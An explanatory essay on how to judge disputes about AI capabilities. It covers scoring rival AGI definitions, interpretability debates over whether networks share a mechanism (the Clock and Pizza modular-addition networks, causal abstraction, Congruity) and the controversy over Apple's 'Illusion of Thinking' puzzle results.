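| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

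DAF-AGI also includes an unscored audit of who controls a definition. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Charter's definition and has financial interests in the verdict, and the Charter names nobody to certify that a system has met the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from an older theory that they do not control, but they adapted the tests and scored the models themselves. ARC Prize runs a public competition and publishes new versions of its benchmark, but its organisers control the tasks.

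A definition is not wrong just because the person proposing it has an interest in the outcome, and Aguilera Briones is careful to keep the audit separate from the scores. That interest matters when money or legal duties depend on whether a system counts as general, as when OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied commercial rights to a declaration of AGI.

The scores are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and criteria, wrote the arrival claim and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether other assessors would give the same scores. The performance definition needs particular caution because Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrases and no organisation had proposed it in that form. A more careful advocate could fix the tasks in advance and name the comparison group, which would raise several of the low scores. The different verdicts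 on the arrival claim are more secure, since anyone can check that doing better on many tasks is a weaker requirement than matching a whole profile.

The criteria also suit one purpose, letting the public decide whether a system has met a definition. Aguilera Briones points out that other purposes would need other priorities. For example, people who want a definition to trigger safety precautions early should accept some false alarms.

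No definition in the table dominates all the others. The definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues come closest. They have identical scores and dominate both the Charter and the performance definition. They fail to dominate *Levels of AGI* only because it scores higher on autonomy. Under Aguilera Briones's rules, either definition could get a high autonomy score by stating clearly whether answering prompts is enough or whether a system must also set its own goals. If both did so, each would dominate every definition in the table except the other.

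Two definitions would still have identical scores while measuring different things. A model could learn unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people do and still be unable to store new long-term memories. Anyone who treats ARC-AGI as a sufficient test would call this model general, Hendrycks and colleagues would not, and DAF-AGI gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

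## When two networks count as using the same mechanism

Definitions of AGI mostly compare systems by what they can do. Other capability claims concern how a system does something, for example that a language model adds numbers the way a person does, or that a large model solves a problem by the same method as a small one. Interpretability researchers have to decide what counts as the same method before they can check such a claim. Since 2023 they have argued about one of the simplest cases, a pair of small networks that add two numbers.

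### Four levels of sameness

Suppose one program adds two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of all 8,100 sums, while another adds the digits column by column and carries. Both give the same answer for every pair of two-digit numbers. The table has no entry for 100 + 250, but the column program still works. Identical outputs on a test therefore don't show that two systems share a mechanism, which matters for predicting what they will do outside the test.

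People can claim that two networks are the same at any of four levels. Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, and they use the same algorithm if they go through the same steps to produce that output. They have the same representation if they hold their intermediate results in the same form, such as points on a circle. They have the same circuit if matching components, connected in the same way, carry out the computation.

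Two networks that match at one level may still differ at the others. For example, two programs could both add column by column, one in decimal and the other in binary, and so share an algorithm but not a representation. Even at the level of function, researchers have to choose whether to compare the networks' answers or their scores. A network that picks one of 59 possible answers first gives each a score, and two networks can always pick the same answer while giving it very different scores.

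### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do this with the 59 numbers from 0 to 58. Each network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives a score called a logit to every possible answer $c$. Its answer is the $c$ with the highest logit.

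The networks usually learned to place the numbers round a circle. If $p$ is 59 and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing, the position of $a$ is

$$E_a = (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described what some networks seemed to do next, which was to add the two angles, like someone moving the hand of a clock. The logit for $c$ is then

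$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

and it reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$. A network can do this with its attention mechanism.

Zhong and colleagues found networks that appeared to use another method, which they called the Pizza. These networks average the two positions instead of adding the angles. The midpoint is

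$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. Each possible answer has its own line, running through two opposite slices of the disc, and the network only has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint. The logit becomes

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

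The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 2 are neighbours and the factor is 0.97. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. The factor is then 0, so every answer gets the same logit. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

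The Pizza requires absolute values but not multiplication, and ordinary neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values. This would explain why networks without adjustable attention seemed more likely to learn it.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues mainly compared two networks. Model A, with fixed attention, seemed to use the Pizza algorithm, while Model B, with standard attention, seemed to use the Clock. They devised two metrics to distinguish the algorithms.

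Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the position of $a$ and to a small change in the position of $b$. For a set $S$ of inputs and possible answers, it is

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A pure Pizza scores 1, because it uses only the average of the two positions, so moving either one has the same effect. For a pure Clock, differentiating the formula gives a similarity of $\cos(w_k(a-b))$, which averages to 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33.

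Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If $L_{i,j}$ is the logit for the correct answer to $i+j$, then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

The numerator is the typical spread among input pairs with the same difference $d$, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. If $d$ explains all of the spread, $q$ is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and those above 0.4 as typical of the Clock.

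The evidence that Model A used the Pizza mechanism was strong. When *The Clock and the Pizza* isolated each of the model's main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Model B matched the Clock less closely than Model A matched the Pizza. Its gradient symmetricity was 0.33, while a perfect Clock would score about 0. The score was calculated from 100 random cases, which gives a standard error of at most 0.1, so the difference is too large to be sampling noise.

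Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same data can learn qualitatively different algorithms. This counts against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to interpret every network from scratch.

### One template for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, May 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

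The ordinary theorem breaks a large problem into smaller ones. For example, a whole number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it if it is between 0 and 90. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, the number could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number up to 90 on both lists is 10.

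This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use overlapping groups of neighbours instead, which they call approximate cosets. On a circle with $k = 17$, numbers that differ by 7 sit next to each other, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. Model A used this circle and two others, with $k = 3$ and $k = 44$. If the correct answer is 10, its two nearest neighbours on each side are:

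| Circle | Step between neighbours | Group around 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 17$ | 7 | 55, 3, **10**, 17, 24 |
| $k = 3$ | 20 | 29, 49, **10**, 30, 50 |
| $k = 44$ | 4 | 2, 6, **10**, 14, 18 |

Only 10 is in all three groups. A real network also picks out several groups that contain the answer and combines them, but its groups are larger, and its neurons respond more strongly to numbers near the centre of a group.

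McCracken and colleagues compare this template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph. Programmers can implement it with different data structures and still call it the same algorithm. On this view, the Clock's multiplication and the Pizza's averaging are implementation details.

Any two algorithms can count as the same if the description is vague enough. "Combine the numbers and output their sum" covers every network that can do the task. The template is more informative because it predicts that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of $n$, the size of the number system. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern over a wide range of $n$. This result was not guaranteed, since one-layer networks that do not learn positions for the numbers use every available spacing, which would be 29 for $n = 59$.

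They also reported a new finding about the first layer of neurons after attention. In both kinds of network, the input to each neuron was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$,

$$N(a,b) = \cos(w_k a + \phi_a) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_b)$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are the phases, which shift each wave along. There is no multiplication in this formula. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons in this layer with products of the two waves, so the two groups disagreed about a matter of fact.

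### A disc instead of a circle

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues followed up in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examined this same layer in one Pizza network and one Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If a network has added the angles by this point, every pair with the same sum should map to the same point, and all 3,481 pairs of numbers should form the outline of a circle. If it has averaged the positions, the pairs should fill a disc.

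They selected the neurons that respond to one spacing $k$, recorded the input to each neuron for every pair, and then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs filled a disc. The Clock predicts the outline of a circle, which would also need only two directions, so the evidence against it is the filled shape.

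Their theorem explains the shape by the phases of the two waves in each neuron. If the phases are the same, the neurons together carry only the sum of the two positions, which produces a disc. Unrelated phases make the neurons carry the two positions separately, producing a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four directions. Neither case produces the Clock's circle in this layer. When the team trained hundreds more networks, the phases mostly matched or nearly matched, whether attention was fixed or standard. A torus appeared in networks of another design, which receive the two positions side by side. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

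The result counts strongly against the earlier account of Model B, because it comes from the published networks and anyone can check it. But it is not independent support for McCracken and colleagues, because the five people who wrote the May paper also wrote the December paper, with two others, and the theorem assumes the kind of neuron that the May paper described.

The data also don't fully support the claim that the two kinds of network work in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in the standard-attention networks respond to the sum of the inputs, so attention does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires. They also recalculated gradient symmetricity using every possible case instead of 100. On a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical, the two kinds of network were 0.78 apart, which they call a very strong difference.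 The networks were only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance, and their ranges overlapped on both metrics. Model B is therefore a poor example of a Clock, but calling it a Pizza leaves out a difference that gradient symmetricity detects.

### New definition or new finding?

This dispute was partly about definitions and partly about evidence. The May 2025 paper mainly changed the definition of "same algorithm". Even a perfect Clock network would use the same algorithm as a Pizza network according to the template, but a different one according to Zhong and colleagues. The December 2025 paper mainly added evidence. It gives good reason to doubt that Model B adds angles in the way the Clock requires, even if one keeps the 2023 definition, under which multiplying and averaging are different algorithms.

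The experiments suggest that a network described as a Clock mostly isn't one. They don't show that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, though reading the two papers together could give that impression. Quine would have expected definitions and facts to shift together like this, but here we can still tell the two apart.

The December paper also broadens a definition of its own. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as the same class of representation, because a simple linear projection turns the torus into the disc:

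$$(E_a,\ E_b) \mapsto E_a + E_b$$

This projection discards the order of the two inputs, which is reasonable because order makes no difference to a sum. But someone who requires two representations to carry the same information could accept all the data and still say that the disc and the torus are different.

### Eighty-five circuits in one network

The argument about Models A and B assumed that each network has one correct description at a given level. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

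They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as simple logical operations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, because the same function can be built in different ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

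The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms, and searched the network for places where each might be running. Both fitted perfectly under the standard causal test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four functions. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The team also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

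The accepted criteria allow many explanations of the XOR network. More experiments of the same kind would not narrow them down, because the network's weights are known and the search of its circuits was complete. Allowing many explanations makes it unclear what it means for two networks to have the same mechanism. Suppose algorithms X and Y both fit one network, and Y and Z both fit another. Whether the two networks have the same mechanism depends on whether they must share every explanation or just one.

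One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if people only want it to predict or control a network. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments this did not narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

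### Swapping values inside a network

The standard causal test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define when a system implements an algorithm. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal values has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the algorithm.

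In one task, there are two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then the right pair, and then compares the two results. If the left pair is red and red and the right pair is blue and green, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no".

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher looks for neurons that might record whether the left pair matches. They run the network on another input whose left pair doesn't match, and copy the values of those neurons into the original run. In the algorithm, neither pair would now match, so the answer would change to "yes". If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it passes the trial. The share of trials it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

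Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is a change to the network. The function $\omega$ translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

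The verdict can depend on which translations the researcher allows. A device might check the left pair and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the right pair separately. An observer can still infer whether the right pair matches, because it does exactly when the left result and the final answer are the same. Geiger and colleagues show that redescribing the device's variables in this way yields the algorithm that checks both pairs. The device implements that algorithm if this redescription is legitimate, but not if each variable in the algorithm must have its own separate part in the device.

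### What happens when any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how great this freedom can be. Researchers who apply the causal test use an alignment map, a function that translates a network's internal states into variables they can match to the algorithm's. The map has to be reversible so that they can change a variable and translate the result back. The simplest map leaves each neuron as it is. A linear map combines neurons through weighted sums, and a non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

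Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- Every layer has at least one possible state that leads to each output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
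- The network solves the task.

The result holds because, if every input leaves a unique trace in the network, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its trace and compute what the algorithm would do with it. When the researcher changes a variable, the map can select an internal state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

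The experiments show that researchers can also find such maps in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models reached 100% intervention accuracy, even though they had learned nothing and did not satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, so a high score on this test can't be good evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

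Philosophers worried about a similar problem long before neural networks became popular. If any mapping between an algorithm and a physical system counts, almost anything seems to implement almost any computation. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this requirement is not enough if people can choose the parts after the fact.

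### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps. Most researchers already use linear ones because they hypothesize that networks store information in linear combinations of neurons. In a useful test, intervention accuracy should rise as a model gets better at the task. With a linear map, the accuracy of the largest Pythia model in the experiment (410 million parameters) rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training.

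But the fact that linear maps worked well in one case does not show that they are right in general. There is strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss those. Sutter and colleagues say their results make them lean towards the linear hypothesis here, but they cannot justify this formally. Their linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

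Generalisation is a better justification. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. A map that fails on new names has probably memorised its examples instead of finding something the network uses. This objection would apply equally to linear and non-linear maps, and it doesn't depend on mathematical taste. Geiger and colleagues likewise recommend studying these questions through generalisation and prediction.

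Requiring a map to generalise lets experiments answer part of the definitional question, but someone still has to decide whether the map should carry over to new names, new sentence structures or other languages.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing a single explanation. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can examine every such network, their test, called Congruity, uses a sample. It compares two networks, 1 and 2, as follows:

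1. Find components of each network that have no effect on how it does the task.
2. Change or remove some of those components to create variants. The variants should still use the same mechanism as the original.
3. Measure how well a linear function can convert the internal states of one network into those of another, and vice versa.
4. Check whether a version of network 1 is at least as close to another version of itself as it is to network 2. If so, add one point. Do the same starting from network 2.
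5. Repeat this $n$ times with new variants, and calculate the score from the total number of points $s$:

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two networks use the same mechanism, a variant from the other network should be as likely to be the closer one as a variant from the same network, so each comparison is like a coin toss. In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons, so $s$ should be about 100 and the score close to 1. If the mechanisms differ, a network should almost always be closer to its own variants. If $s$ were 190, for example, the score would be 0.1.

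To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva built six solutions by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to detect duplicates. For each solution they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all of which were at least 96% accurate.

Variants of the same solution had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the test separated the two broad approaches very well. It is less clear from a score of 0.43 whether two different sorting solutions use "the same mechanism". Sun and Toneva suggest reading the score as a matter of degree.

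They then applied Congruity to OpenAI's GPT-2 models and to Pythia models, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The Congruity scores matched these findings, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

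The evidence from these models is weaker than it looks, because the models that share a circuit also belong to the same family. Models in a family have similar designs and training, which could make their internal states similar even if they use different mechanisms. A harder test would use two models from one family with different mechanisms, or two models from different families with the same mechanism. A few Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

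No single score works as a threshold for every comparison either. Another experiment compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text. The score was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting solutions, although few people would say that the two language tasks are more alike than two ways of sorting a list.

Judging congruity also requires choosing a level of abstraction. At the most detailed level, the only description of a network is the network itself, so no other network can share its mechanism. At the most abstract level, the description is a single box that turns inputs into outputs, so every network with the same outputs shares the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva argue that defining equivalence without choosing a level leads to absurd results. In their test, whoever decides which changes may produce a variant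 also sets the level.

This choice would affect the Congruity score for a true Clock network and a Pizza network. A tester who accepts McCracken and colleagues' template could allow variants that replace averaging with multiplication, because both count as the same algorithm. The Pizza network's variants would then include Clocks, which would tend to raise the score. A tester who follows Zhong and colleagues would exclude those variants and could get a much lower score.

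## Questions that reveal which kind of dispute it is

Two testers can give the same pair of networks different Congruity scores because they measured the networks differently, or because they mean different things by "mechanism". In principle, you could tell which by asking what they would say if they had all the results, but people may misjudge how they would react to results they haven't seen. They can answer the following four questions now, and each helps show which kind of dispute they are having, though each can also mislead.

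### Take the word away

In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a statement that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, and their disagreement about it isn't just about another word, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal.

Both outcomes occur in the argument about Clock and Pizza networks. If the two sides can't use the phrase "same algorithm", they can still disagree about what Model B's attention computes, but not about whether the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm.

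The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a version for everyday argument in his 2008 essay "Taboo Your Words". He named it after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or closely related words. One of his examples is the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person replaces "sound" with vibrations in the air, the other with an experience in somebody's mind, and they find they agree about whether each occurs. The ban on closely related words matters because someone who replaces "reasoning" with "real thinking" has only moved the argument to another word.

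The method can fail with very basic terms. Chalmers thinks that some concepts may not break down into simpler ones, and "ought" is a leading candidate. Two people could agree on every other fact about a lie but disagree about whether someone ought to have told it, and have only moral words to express their disagreement. Few people would conclude that they were only arguing about a word. "General" and "emergent" are probably not basic in this way, since researchers have already defined them in several other terms. "Reasoning" is harder to classify, because some people use it to mean a series of steps and others think it requires conscious understanding.

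### Compare predictions

The parties can also choose an experiment that nobody has run and write down the scores they expect. If their predictions differ, they disagree at least partly about the facts. If their predictions match across many varied experiments, the disagreement is probably about a definition.

If two sides predict the same result for one experiment, that is weak evidence that they agree on the facts, because their predictions may differ for other experiments. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by the blogger elsiejang1, discusses a January 2026 report on the automation of AI research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report describes one group of researchers who expect rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and another who expect progress to level off before that. Both groups could predict that next year's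 models will automate more research tasks and still have a factual disagreement about later years.

The predictions must also be about scores or other observable outcomes. "The model will fail to reason about the new puzzles" is no use, because it contains the disputed word "reason".

### Ask what would change each side's mind

Suppose someone asks each side what result would make it give up its claim. If both sides name results of the same experiment, they can run it. If one side says no result would, its claim may depend on a definition, which the other side can ask for.

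A dispute may also depend on a flexible theory. According to the CSET report, people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against them. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group can blame poor software tools that will soon improve. When models automate more tasks, the second group can reply that these are the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Both replies are examples of Duhem's problem, since each protects the main prediction by revising an assumption around it, not the meaning of a word.

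A deadline makes the question harder to evade. For example, a reader can ask someone who blames the software tools how well they expect models to do a year after better tools arrive, and whether a lower score would change their mind.

### Ask what the verdict is for

Disputes about definitions can also be worth having outside laws and contracts, as the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in their 2013 article "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms". They describe exchanges in which people use a word in rival ways in order to argue about how everyone should use it, which they call metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two people who know all about the racehorse Secretariat disagree about whether he was an athlete. Their dispute is about whether horses should be candidates for the honours that go with the word.

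A practical step is to ask what someone will do differently if the answer to the disputed question is yes, and then which definition best serves that decision. Part of the second question may be testable by experiment, as Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness is. This step fails when the parties have different purposes, or when one of them hides a purpose, such as winning a contract. Parties with different purposes can use two terms.

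Arguments for and against a definition can be better or worse even when no experiment can settle the dispute. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* if it has no accessible correct answer to check against and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can make progress on it by debating. One of their examples is whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive concept. They think it is easier to judge an argument about such a question than to judge the answer, and they rated 951 critiques for qualities such as how central the attacked point was and how successful the attack was. One person gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the dataset is limited evidence that people in general would agree on such ratings.

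### The "Illusion of Thinking"

All four questions apply to the dispute that began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. It used four puzzles of adjustable size and gave each model 25 attempts at each size. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

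In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, on nearly every attempt, but almost never solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With three pairs the solution takes 11 crossings, but the same model usually broke a rule by about the fourth.

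The models also wrote less working once the puzzles got hard enough, and they did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for the solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as evidence that even the newest models do not reason reliably on problems unlike their training data.

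Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It made three main objections. Long Hanoi solutions could exceed the number of tokens a model can write, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing those puzzles. Finally, when Lawsen prompted several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk tower rather than list its 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a firm result.

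### What experiments could settle

If both sides stop using the word "reasoning", they still disagree about why the lists of moves went wrong at eight disks and whether models can solve the River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions. So the dispute was partly evidential, and researchers made progress on that part.

The output limit cannot directly explain the failures at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well below the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. That could explain an incomplete list of moves, but it explains an illegal move at move 40 only if choosing to stop early also makes models less accurate.

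If long answers were the obstacle, breaking the task into pieces should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is good evidence that answer length isn't the whole explanation. But the new format also made the task harder in one way, because the model had to work out from the position alone where it was in the plan. *LEAD* (2026) avoids this problem by including the best strategy in the prompt and requiring the model to write each move and the resulting position, so testers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly tracked position.

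On River Crossing, the critics were mostly right. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles, ten times each, and it had little trouble with most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because that puzzle takes almost no planning. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating these steps gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Even so, the model kept a long sequence free of errors, and it also solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed to solve.

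Shojaee and colleagues' finding that supplying an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help is also weaker than it looks for Checker Jumping, one of the two puzzles they tried. In this puzzle, the player swaps two rows of counters by sliding and jumping. The supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have had to explore many dead ends. The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi did give a direct procedure, so the finding holds for that puzzle.

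### A sudden fall without a sudden change

The word "collapse" suggests that something in the model gives way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a rival explanation for errors on long, repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. They suppose that small errors in a model's attention add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: $r$, a noise rate, and $q$, roughly the number of directions in which a plausible error can go. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

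$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $a$ is the chance of a perfect answer and $c$ is the length of the task. The square matters because it makes long tasks much harder than a fixed chance of error at each move would. The table compares the two assumptions for a model that gets five disks right 95% of the time. The figures are illustrations, not fits to data.

| Disks | Moves | Fixed error rate per move | Accumulating errors ($q = 2$) |
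|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 43% | 1% |

Accumulating errors, unlike a fixed error rate, can explain why Claude went from nearly perfect at five disks to nearly zero at eight, even though the model in this column works the same way at every size. The drop looks sudden partly because the horizontal axis shows the number of disks, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

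Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models, and it generally fitted well. They also found systematic deviations in some cases and a complete failure in one. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models, as the paper discloses.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. It reports high accuracy on small puzzles and a steep drop, often of more than 50%, beyond some size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Stronger models have since replaced those two, so the study is only weak evidence about the best current systems.

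Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to fall gradually if models follow algorithms and abruptly if they match patterns. But accumulating errors would also make accuracy fall abruptly in a model that follows an algorithm throughout, so an abrupt drop does not distinguish the two hypotheses. A better experiment would compare accuracy on familiar puzzles with accuracy on newly invented ones that need equally long solutions, because pattern matching should produce a large gap between them and accumulating errors should not.

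### What was left about "reasoning"

Suppose everyone accepts that a model can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but makes a mistake when it lists 255 moves itself. Whether it reasons about the puzzle depends on what reasoning requires:

| What reasoning requires | Used by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every step valid, from start to goal | Utsho and colleagues | No |
| Understanding the problem and carrying out the steps without tools | Shojaee and colleagues | No |
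| Knowing the method, as a correct program shows | Lawsen | Yes |
| Reliable success on problems unlike the training data | Marcus | Undecided, because the puzzle is famous |

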